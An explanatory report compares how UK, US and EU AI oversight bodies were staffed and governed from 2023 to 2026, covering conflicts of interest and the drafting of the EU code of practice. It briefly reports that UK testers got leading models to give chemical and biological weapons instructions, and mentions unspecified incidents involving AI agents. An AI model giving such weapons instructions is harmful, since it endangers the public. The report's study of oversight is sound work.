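# Was industry-staffed AI oversight lenient or rigorous? The evidence from the US, UK and EU, 2023 to 2026

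## The oversight bodies and what would count as lenient or rigorous

Between 2023 and 2026 the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each set up a public body to examine the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the frontier developers. A public body that tests, monitors or regulates them is an oversight body, even if it cannot compel them to do anything. The new bodies needed people who understood the technology, and some of the people they hired had an industry background, meaning they had worked for AI developers or invested in them. The movement of people between an industry and the public bodies that oversee it, known as the revolving door, has long raised the worry that officials may go easy on former colleagues. There is also a hope that people who have built these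 systems will know where to look for faults.

The three bodies have such different legal powers that simply comparing their results would be misleading about how lenient or rigorous they were.

### The three bodies

The British body grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That November Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, recounts. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority use of public computing facilities worth over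 £1.5 billion.

The UK institute has no regulatory power. It relies on voluntary access, meaning developers choose whether to let it test models before release and how much to show it. The institute describes its access to companies' development approaches as "privileged", whereas The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both may be true, for different companies or levels of detail, but the institute has no right to this information. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model's hacking abilities, the institute was the only government organization outside the United States that got to test it for safety, and Anthropic could have refused.

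The US institute started on similar terms. The Biden administration announced it in 2023, and it signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic to see new models and suggest improvements before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) announced that the institute would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

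The center still works by voluntary agreement under its latest name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mandate, which covers tests for demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center is also industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government, and its duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

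The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission established it by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), some months before the Act entered into force. In July 2026 it had 145 staff in six teams. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) puts 34 of them in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, so about half the staff work in the two teams closest to frontier developers. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even those may not be enough, since a Pour Demain report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

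Unlike its British and American counterparts, the AI Office can compel developers to comply, but it could not do so for the first year of their legal duties. Those duties began on 2 August 2025. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that legislators delayed the article on fines, which took effect with the powers of investigation on 2 August 2026. Until then, the Office had to rely on drafting and persuasion, much as its counterparts did.

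Since that date the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires each demand to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and allows the Office to open a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101* of the same text extends the fines to developers that supply misleading information or refuse access to a model. The company has a right to be heard before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

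The Office has not rushed to use these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) keeps talks with companies about compliance as the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks fall short. Even so, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers and found the Office's earlier supervision "very cooperative".

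This legal difference makes it harder to judge how staffing affects leniency. The UK and US institutes test by agreement and can lose access if they embarrass the company that granted it, so they have a reason to be tactful regardless of who works there. The AI Office has had less reason to be tactful since August 2026.

### Why a weak rule does not show capture

People who distrust the revolving door often call its result regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more strictly, as a policy outcome that runs against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through a particular mechanism. Under this definition, a bad policy that industry had no hand in is a policy failure rather than capture. A policy that serves the public well is not capture either, even if companies lobbied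 hard for it.

Besides harmful rules, Wei and colleagues count biased or absent enforcement as a harmful outcome, along with defects in an agency's structure, such as too little money or a double mandate of which the agency carries out only one part. The US institute has a small budget and a double mandate to test American companies' models and to defend those companies against foreign regulation. These could be symptoms of capture, but we can't tell from them who wanted the institute to be set up this way.

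When the institute was renamed in 2025, Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. He was stating the policy of an elected government. The president may have believed in that policy, his voters may have wanted it, and companies may have lobbied for it. Only the lobbying would meet the second condition, and it would have influenced the White House or the department, which are above the institute. An institute with no former industry employees would have received the same name and instructions. Blaming the institute's staff for a softer policy would require evidence that they, and not their superiors, softened it.

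A regulator with strict rules can still be captured by industry. In the classic model, which goes back to a 1971 paper by George Stigler, established firms welcome heavy regulation because it keeps new competitors out. A licensing scheme that only the richest developers could afford might be demanding and still protect those developers from competition.

The public interest is also hard to define. People who put innovation first and people who put precaution first will disagree about whether a light rule did any harm, and Wei and colleagues leave the question open because the goals of AI regulation are themselves in dispute. They also warn against declaring AI policy captured while the debates over it continue. Calling a body "lenient" or "rigorous" is a more modest judgment about how much it demanded and disclosed, which can be established without first settling what the public interest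 required.

### Four outcomes to look for

Oversight can be judged lenient or rigorous by four outcomes. One is the stringency of rules, meaning whether they are binding, whom they cover, what they require, who checks compliance, and what the penalties are for a breach. A text can be strict in some of these respects and lax in others. The EU's code of practice of July 2025, for instance, is voluntary, but it spells out how developers can meet duties that are binding. In Britain and America, stringency is a poor measure of the institutes themselves, because ministers and legislators make the binding rules.

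All three bodies can be judged on whether they publish unfavourable findings, since none of them needs legal power over a developer to report a fault. For the US institute, however, criticism of a foreign rival's model is weak evidence that it is firm with OpenAI or Google. Its mandate singles out "adversary" systems for evaluation, and in 2026 it completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

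Public criticism of named developers goes further than publishing a result, because an official assigns blame. On 11 September 2026 a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was high time for "these providers to get their house in order", and mentioned that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The rebuke was unusually blunt but had no legal effect. Regnier also speaks for the whole Commission, so his remarks are doubtful evidence of what the AI Office's staff think.

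Formal action means the use of legal powers, from a request for information up to a fine or a recall. Only the AI Office has such powers. The UK institute cannot fine anyone, so its lack of fines is not a sign of leniency. The AI Office had held its powers for only four months by early December 2026, which left little time to use them. People outside the Office's staff can also prompt formal steps. The Act lets its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes channels for complaints and for whistleblowers at AI companies.

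The same body can look rigorous on some of the four outcomes and lenient on others. The UK institute is the clearest example. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and have got AI systems to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons. They share their findings with the company, which tries to fix the faults and reports back. According to The Star, the institute publishes research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. The institute is rigorous judged by the faults it finds, but it might look timid judged by its public criticism of developers, and it has no score on formal action.

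The institute's discretion has three possible explanations, any of which would produce the same silence. A detailed account of how to extract an anthrax recipe from a chatbot would help people who want to misuse it, and the New York Times withheld the name of the system it saw fail in this way. The institute also needs the companies' goodwill for the next test. Or its staff may feel protective of former colleagues.

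The American record has a similar gap between testing and disclosure. The US institute had deep access to models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. But NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presents the aim as "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the remedy to the developer. Later in the year the institute stopped publishing its research, and from August members of Congress were asking why. ABC News reports, citing two former officials, that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The decision to stop publishing may have been made well above the people who run the tests.

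### Three accounts of officials from industry

An industry background might make officials lenient because they share the industry's outlook and feel loyal to it. Wei and colleagues list "cultural capture" among the mechanisms of influence, in which officials adopt the positions of people they see as their own group, people in their social networks, or people whose status they admire. Their example is a former business executive who becomes a regulator but still identifies with the industry. This requires no bribe or instruction, and the official may sincerely believe that the companies are right. Officials who hope to return to industry may also have a financial reason to favour it. Some UK staff described their time in government as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expected it to be temporary. If this account is right, officials should be lenient, and more so towards a former employer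 than towards its rivals.

The expertise account predicts nearly the opposite: oversight should be stricter and better aimed, with requirements that are hard to satisfy with paperwork alone. Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and they can choose what to reveal. Someone who has trained or tested such models knows which documents ought to exist and which test results look too good. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable because it brings regulators technical knowledge. But people can gain this expertise outside industry. The head of the UK institute's red team, which attacks models to expose their weaknesses, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. If academics and intelligence officers find as many faults as former company employees do, then what matters is expertise rather than industry background.

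A third possibility is selection. People who leave a developer for a government post are not a random sample of its employees, and some may leave because they think the company is careless. The pay suggests that they move for reasons other than money. Below the senior leadership, UK staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. If the people who move are critics of the industry, their oversight should be strict, but that strictness would come from who chose to move rather than from their experience in industry.

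Low pay is only partial evidence for this. A person can take a pay cut out of public spirit and still think well of a former employer. Governments also choose whom to appoint. A minister who wants light regulation can pick people friendly to the industry, and a body that depends on companies for voluntary access may prefer people they trust. The table therefore gives the predictions for the case in which the people who move are critics.

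| Outcome | Shared outlook and loyalty | Expertise | Selection of critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringency of rules | Fewer binding duties, more exemptions | Precise duties that are hard to evade | Heavy duties, above all on the risks that made people leave |
| Unfavourable findings | Few, or kept private | Many faults found, with no clear prediction about publication | Published wherever law and superiors permit |
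| Public criticism of named developers | Rare, especially of a former employer | No clear prediction | Frequent, perhaps sharpest for a former employer |
| Formal action | Late, after long informal talks | Well-aimed requests and orders | Early and willing |

The expertise account predicts little about candour, because being able to find a fault doesn't imply being willing to make it public. A body could therefore confirm both the expertise and loyalty accounts, if its staff were skilled enough to break every model but told only the company out of loyalty. The most telling comparison would be between how officials treat a former employer and how they treat its rivals. Leniency from loyalty should favour companies where an official has worked, while caution about access or orders from a minister should affect all companies more evenly. Making this comparison requires knowing who worked where,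 and when.

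## Who led and staffed the oversight bodies

The career histories of the three bodies' leaders are mostly public, but those of their staff mostly are not. The table below lists leaders and senior technical staff from 2023 to 2026. It also includes three White House advisers who did not work for the US institute but helped set the policy it had to follow.

It also separates several kinds of industry background, because they create different incentives. A safety researcher at a frontier developer is paid to find out what could go wrong with a model, whereas an investor makes money if the company grows. But employees of AI companies often hold shares, so a safety researcher may also profit from the company's growth. Where the table has "not reported", the person may have had no conflict of interest, or one that officials dealt with privately.

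| Name | Role and dates | Earlier career | Kind of industry tie | Financial interests and how officials handled them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK institute** | | | | |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair since June 2023 | Technology investor and founder | Investor | Sold stakes in Anthropic and three other AI companies at June 2023 prices; recusals |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director, to 2025 | Civil service | None known | Not reported |
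| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, autumn 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | None known | Not reported |
| Henry de Zoete | Director since August 2026 | Government adviser, start-up founder | Investor, AI holdings unclear | Stakes in over 100 start-ups; arrangement not reported |
| Jade Leung | Joined October 2023; chief technology officer, later vice-chair | OpenAI | Governance staff | Not reported |
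| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist, April 2024 to 2026 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Safety researcher | Not reported |
| Pawan Mudigonda | Research director in 2026 | Google DeepMind | Capabilities researcher | Not reported |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director in 2026 | Oxford University, DeepMind | Academic with a company research post | Not reported |
| Nate Burnikell | Joined 2023; chief strategy officer since August 2026 | Civil service | None known | Not reported |
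| **US institute** | | | | |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, February 2024 to February 2025 | White House economic adviser | None at an AI developer | Not reported |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety from April 2024 | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center | Safety researcher | Gave up a seat on Anthropic's oversight trust |
| Chris Fall | Director, April to July 2026 | Energy Department | None known | Not reported |
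| Arvind Raman | Acting director from July 2026 | Purdue University | None known | Not reported |
| **White House** | | | | |
| David Sacks | AI and cryptocurrency adviser, January 2025 to early 2026 | Venture capitalist | Investor | Sold some holdings, kept over 400 AI-linked ones under waivers |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior AI policy adviser, to June 2026 | Technology executive, venture capitalist | Commercial staff and investor | Not reported |
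| Michael Kratsios | Science and technology director since March 2025 | Scale AI | Commercial staff with shares | Scale AI holdings gone from his 2026 disclosure |
| **AI Office** | | | | |
| Lucilla Sioli | First head, from 2024 | European Commission | None known | EU staff rules |

### Directors and technical leaders

Five of the nine UK leaders had worked for a frontier developer or, in Hogarth's case, invested in one. De Zoete may also have invested in one. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) quotes him calling himself an "angel investor in over a hundred start-ups" in March 2026, but does not list the companies.

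None of the institute's three directors came from a frontier developer, however. Ilott had worked on Brexit, the Covid response and domestic policy in the prime minister's office, according to his government biography, *Ollie Ilott*. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported from Beaumont's LinkedIn page that he had held government posts since 2007. He returned to GCHQ when de Zoete replaced him. De Zoete had advised Michael Gove and Rishi Sunak, and had founded a company that helped households save on their bills. The research and evaluation teams were also led for a time by a civil servant, Burnikell, as deputy director. He had earlier worked on the scheme that found homes for Ukrainian refugees, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

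The US institute's leaders also came from government or academia. Kelly came from the Biden White House. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that in 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but replaced him with Fall before he had finished joining. Fall had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, according to MeriTalk. He resigned after three months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Raman, the director of NIST, would also run the institute. Raman was an engineering dean whose NIST post is his first in federal service, according to ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026). Christiano was the exception among the senior staff, having led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended before founding a nonprofit that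 studies the same problem.

This weakens a simple version of the loyalty account. A director normally has more say than a head of research over what a government body publishes and how it deals with companies. If the two institutes were discreet about frontier developers, their directors were not doing so to protect a former employer. Senior technical staff still had influence, since they decide what to test for and advise on how serious a result is.

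### Differences among the former company staff

The technical leaders from industry had done different jobs there. Leung spent almost three years at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, before OpenAI hired her in 2021 as a governance and policy adviser, according to UKTN (2025). She rose to lead OpenAI's governance work. Mudigonda belonged to the DeepMind team behind AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to devise new algorithms. If the people who leave industry for government tend to be its critics, he is a less obvious example than a safety researcher would be, because his work made AI more capable. Summerfield's entry on the AI Security Institute's page mentions his Oxford laboratory but not his years as a research scientist at DeepMind, so a count based on short official biographies can miss industry ties.

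Irving, who had led safety teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind, gives the fullest account of why someone would make the move. *Why I joined AISI* argues that most people at AI companies mean well but that market forces constantly push them to put speed before caution. Irving also worried that safety research inside a company speeds up AI progress overall, and he found the arguments for doing it anyway "uneasy to live in day to day". These reasons fit the selection account well, but he was writing to recruit other researchers, which gave him a reason to make government work sound attractive.

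In a later essay, *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave in 2026, Irving admits that he joined the institute with his "AI lab blinders on". He had assumed that most useful safety research had to happen inside companies, where researchers have deeper access to models, and he came to think this was wrong. He partly blames groupthink for the narrow range of safety strategies that companies pursue. So a critic of the industry can bring some of its assumptions into government and take time to lose them. Irving's case supports both selection and shared outlook, and a table of former employers can't show which matters more for anyone else.

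Officials' later jobs are relevant to the worry that they favour future employers. Ilott was promoted within the civil service, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. Irving planned to start a nonprofit research organization while continuing to advise the institute. Brigit Goebelbecker, the institute's strategy principal, left to run a charity, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. None of these four went to a frontier developer, but they include only announced departures, and a junior engineer who returned to OpenAI would probably attract no notice. Kelly went to work for Anthropic after leaving the US institute.

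The best-known British move was Matt Clifford's. He helped build the taskforce that became the UK institute and later advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research with public money. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September to the AI minister from the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the Anthropic post as a global lobbying role and the overlap as "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody had accused him of acting improperly. ARIA doesn't oversee AI developers, so the case is weak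 evidence about the institute's conduct, but it does show that helping to create an oversight body can lead to a senior job at a company that body tests.

### What Hogarth sold

Hogarth had the most obvious conflict of interest in the British institute and the best-documented arrangement for dealing with one. When he became chair in June 2023, he held stakes in four companies within its remit: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), records that he sold the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that the department considered out of scope. He kept his Stability AI shares under an arrangement that denies him any personal gain from them.

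The terms of sale were unusually strict. The department fixed the price as of the month Hogarth took the job, so that he could not profit from any later rise in value. This mattered most for Anthropic, which was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. The Star reported in May 2026 that its value could soon reach $900 billion, a 225-fold rise, although an early investor's gain would be smaller because issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders. After the sale, Hogarth no longer had a financial reason to be lenient with Anthropic.

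Hogarth is still a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope, and out of government procurement involving companies in which he has a financial interest. He also promised not to share the institute's confidential information with his outside interests. These promises are harder for an outsider to check than a sale.

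The department did not publish the details at first. In September 2023 Baroness Stowell, who chaired a House of Lords committee, asked the department how it was handling Hogarth's conflicts. Its most senior civil servant refused to publish the department's joint statement with Hogarth because it was "commercially sensitive" (Munby, 2023). According to the letter, the department was still "putting in place" measures for each holding in October, four months after Hogarth started the job. The register gives no dates for the sales, so Hogarth may have held some of the shares during the taskforce's first months. The fixed price would have prevented any gain in that period if the parties had already agreed to it.

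The register, last revised in February 2025, is out of date. It lists Hogarth's term as ending in December 2025, but the institute still names him as chair. The government has also abolished the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office.

According to Munby's letter, the department's normal conflicts policy applied to everyone in the taskforce, and people who leave come under the business appointment rules, which govern the jobs that former officials may take. Ministerial appointees such as Hogarth and Clifford must also declare their interests, and DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) records that Clifford sold his shares in Faculty too. No comparable record is public for Leung, Irving or Mudigonda, though their managers may know what they held. If any of them kept shares in OpenAI or Google, they would have had a more direct financial interest in a company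 under test than Hogarth had after his sales.

De Zoete's case is similar. In March 2026 his job was to attract investment and help British technology companies grow. Five months later he was running the AI Security Institute, which looks for dangers in AI. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports the appointment without mentioning what will happen to his investments. Most of the hundred or so companies he has invested in may have nothing to do with frontier AI, but a short public list would remove the doubt.

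### Waivers and sales in the White House

American law handles conflicts of interest through disclosure, recusal and the sale of assets, with exceptions when the government grants a waiver. An ethics agreement on file at the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) shows the usual form of recusal for a senior appointee. The appointee agrees to stay out of any matter with a "direct and predictable effect" on the interests in question without first getting a written waiver, and to certify compliance within 90 days of confirmation.

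Sacks received such waivers and also sold some of his investments. Axios (2025) reported a White House memo that June describing him as selling holdings in xAI, Meta and similar companies. But he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still held more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked the rigorous analysis they needed. Sacks answered that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of holdings at a cost to himself, and that the OGE had approved the waivers. Selling his xAI and Meta holdings removed his stake in two frontier developers, but the remaining companies could still gain from light regulation of AI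 in general.

Sacks also kept his job at Craft Ventures. He could do so because he was a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter in which eight members of Congress asked whether he had passed that limit. They calculated that he would have reached it on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The White House counted only the days he worked as adviser, and did not publish the total. According to an earlier letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, the public could not check the claims in his cryptocurrency waiver because his financial disclosure form was not available.

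Krishnan had worked for Microsoft, Facebook and three other technology companies before he joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2021. He invested in social media there and then ran a London office that backed cryptocurrency companies, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), so his work had less to do with AI than the firm's name suggests. The Revolving Door Project campaigns against corporate influence in government, but its profile gives specific jobs and dates. In office, Krishnan helped to broker early-access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. A former technology executive may find it easier to get such companies to open their models to the government, but he may also ask less of them in return. The deals alone are not enough evidence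 to separate the two effects.

Kratsios is the clearest example of commercial staff. He was a managing director of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, from 2021 to January 2025. ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios* reproduces his first disclosure, which lists $751,000 in salary and bonus from the company, vested stock options worth between $1 million and $5 million, and shares in the same range. *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Kratsios, 2026) lists neither the options nor the shares. Only a retirement plan invested in a general fund, a health savings account and a final payment of $21,953 remained. The form lists no transactions, so it doesn't show when he gave up the options or what he got for them. It also gives January 2021 as the end of his employment, evidently a mistake for January 2025, since he joined in March 2021.

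Kratsios and Hogarth thus gave up their main AI holdings, while Sacks kept many of his. The investors' influence in Washington also changed. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes how Sacks moved to an advisory council on science and technology in 2026 and Krishnan prepared to leave, while power shifted to cabinet members and to Ryan Baasch, an economic aide who shared the two men's approach. In October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force with 120 days to report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If investors at the top made American policy lenient, it should have been most lenient between early 2025 and the spring of 2026.

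### The AI Office and the authors of the code

Sioli, the AI Office's first head, came from within the Commission. She had been its director for AI and digital industry, so her career had been in technology policy rather than in the technology sector. EU officials must declare interests that could compromise their independence. For two years after leaving, they must also notify their former institution before taking another job.

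Outside experts led the drafting of the code of practice. The Commission appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs in 2024, most of them from universities and research institutes, though some had also worked in industry. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who chaired one of the groups on severe risks, had co-founded the company Element AI. Nuria Oliver, a co-chair of the group on transparency and copyright, had worked at Microsoft, Telefónica and Vodafone.

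The Commission also hired contractors, including the consultancy Wavestone, to help run the process. Consultancies have a different incentive from former employees, since they may hope to sell advice to the companies the rules affect. These contractors would not appear on a list of the Office's own staff.

### How much of the workforce is visible

Systematic data on careers is rare. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers of US federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This counts modestly against the idea that officials use AI posts to move into a new industry. But chief AI officers manage how their own agencies use AI, and their incentives may differ from those of officials who test or regulate frontier developers. The sample is also small enough that three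 or four unusual careers would noticeably shift the percentages. Finally, the study tracks where officials went afterwards, not how they treated companies while in office.

Watchdog groups collect a different kind of evidence, such as the links between Biden administration officials and the AI industry gathered in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026). A collection like this can show that officials move between government and the industry, but it cannot show what share of them do without a count of those who went elsewhere.

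There is hardly any evidence about where ordinary staff worked before. The UK institute's page lists past employers for six leaders but describes its more than 100 technical staff only as coming from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", so at least 94% of its people have no individual career record there. The true figure is probably higher, because the page also mentions policy, operations and strategy teams without giving their size, and Goebelbecker's new employer says the institute has grown to "hundreds" of staff. With 200 employees, the figure would be 97%. Some of these people have personal websites or LinkedIn profiles, so a patient researcher could reduce the gap.

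The AI Office publishes staff figures by team, but these don't show where staff worked before. For the US institute, even the total number of staff is unclear, which makes it hard to calculate what share came from industry.

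## How the EU code of practice changed between drafts

The drafts of the EU code of practice are public, so they allow a more direct check of whether overseers were lenient than staffing records, which show only who was in a position to be. In notes to two of the drafts, the drafters explain what they changed and often who had asked for the change.

The code covers two sets of duties under the AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy on copyright. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Companies that sign the code promise to take specific steps to meet these duties, while others must show in some other way that they comply. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of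 Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

### Chairs, working groups and provider workshops

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They divided into four working groups. One wrote the rules on transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. The AI Office gave them organisational support and legal advice.

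According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including academics, developers, national governments and civil society groups. They sent 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, each working group held a meeting after the first draft where the chairs invited a "balanced set of stakeholders" to speak. Everyone else could ask the chairs questions. The chairs also held separate workshops for model providers, the companies the code would cover, and met national governments and members of the European Parliament.

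The drafting was hurried. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs published the second three weeks later. The chairs conceded that some parts of the second draft were unchanged only because they had not yet got to them. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and just over three weeks before the duties began.

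### Six points compared

The table marks each change by its main direction.

| Point | November to December 2024 | December 2024 to March 2025 | March to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that developers must assess | Clearer: criteria for the list added | Weaker: discrimination becomes optional | Slightly stricter: a fuller search for other risks |
| Outside evaluation | Weaker: required only in stated cases | Stricter test for exemption, but a later start | Little change |
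| Incident reporting | Weaker: reports of near misses become voluntary | Stricter: deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Stricter: records kept for longer |
| Public disclosure | Weaker: more redaction allowed | Weaker: only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Weaker: summaries are enough |
| Whistleblower protection | Clearer: EU law restated | Mixed: less detail, but small companies covered | Weaker: a promise becomes an example |
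| Copyright | Stricter: new obligations | Weaker: fewer checks on training data | Mixed: data checks dropped, safeguards on output firmer |

The rules on incident reporting tightened the most. The December draft, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, set no fixed deadlines and let companies concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths. The March draft gave them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity incident or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), 10 for grave physical harm and 15 for other serious harm. The chairs also extended the period for keeping records from 12 months to 36, and the final text extends it to five years. But the chairs' notes describe broad agreement among participants that incident reporting was important,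 so these changes are weak evidence of whether the chairs would stand up to companies.

Outside evaluation was more contentious. Companies worried that the November draft would lead to advance approval, while other participants wanted mandatory testing before release. Under the December draft, a company needed outside assessors only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the model itself. The March draft made outside assessment the default and tightened the exemption. The company had to know a comparison model well, which in practice meant one of its own or a fully open-source one. The exempt model had to score no higher than the comparison model on the relevant benchmarks and have no additional capabilities, so a company's most capable new model could hardly qualify.

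The chairs also softened the requirement by delaying it until November 2025, because participants doubted that there were enough qualified assessors. A company that searched for an assessor and found none could still release its model if it accounted for the extra uncertainty. The final text keeps this exception and the one for models similar to safe ones. If qualified assessors stay scarce, the exception for failed searches could excuse the models that most need outside evaluation.

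The list of risks that developers must assess became shorter. In December it had five entries: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. In March the chairs moved discrimination to a list of other risks for "potential consideration". They also rewrote the entry on manipulation, removing large-scale election interference from its examples.

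The chairs said the risks they had left out were serious, but argued that data protection law, the Digital Services Act and other parts of the AI Act dealt with them better. The argument has some force, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler program for screening job applicants can also discriminate. The final text still lists four risks that companies must assess, but it also makes them work through broader categories, including fundamental rights, when they look for others.

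The code's public disclosure requirements weakened with each revision. Companies had complained that publishing their safety reports was burdensome and went beyond the Act. In December the chairs let them remove commercially sensitive details or publish shorter documents, such as the model cards that many already issued. In March the chairs limited publication to cases where it was necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, although they acknowledged that publication was already common practice in the industry. The code therefore required less openness than some companies practised voluntarily. Companies still had to send the full reports to the AI Office. This arrangement, like the UK institute's practice of sharing findings privately, could support rigorous oversight, but the public would have little means of judging it.

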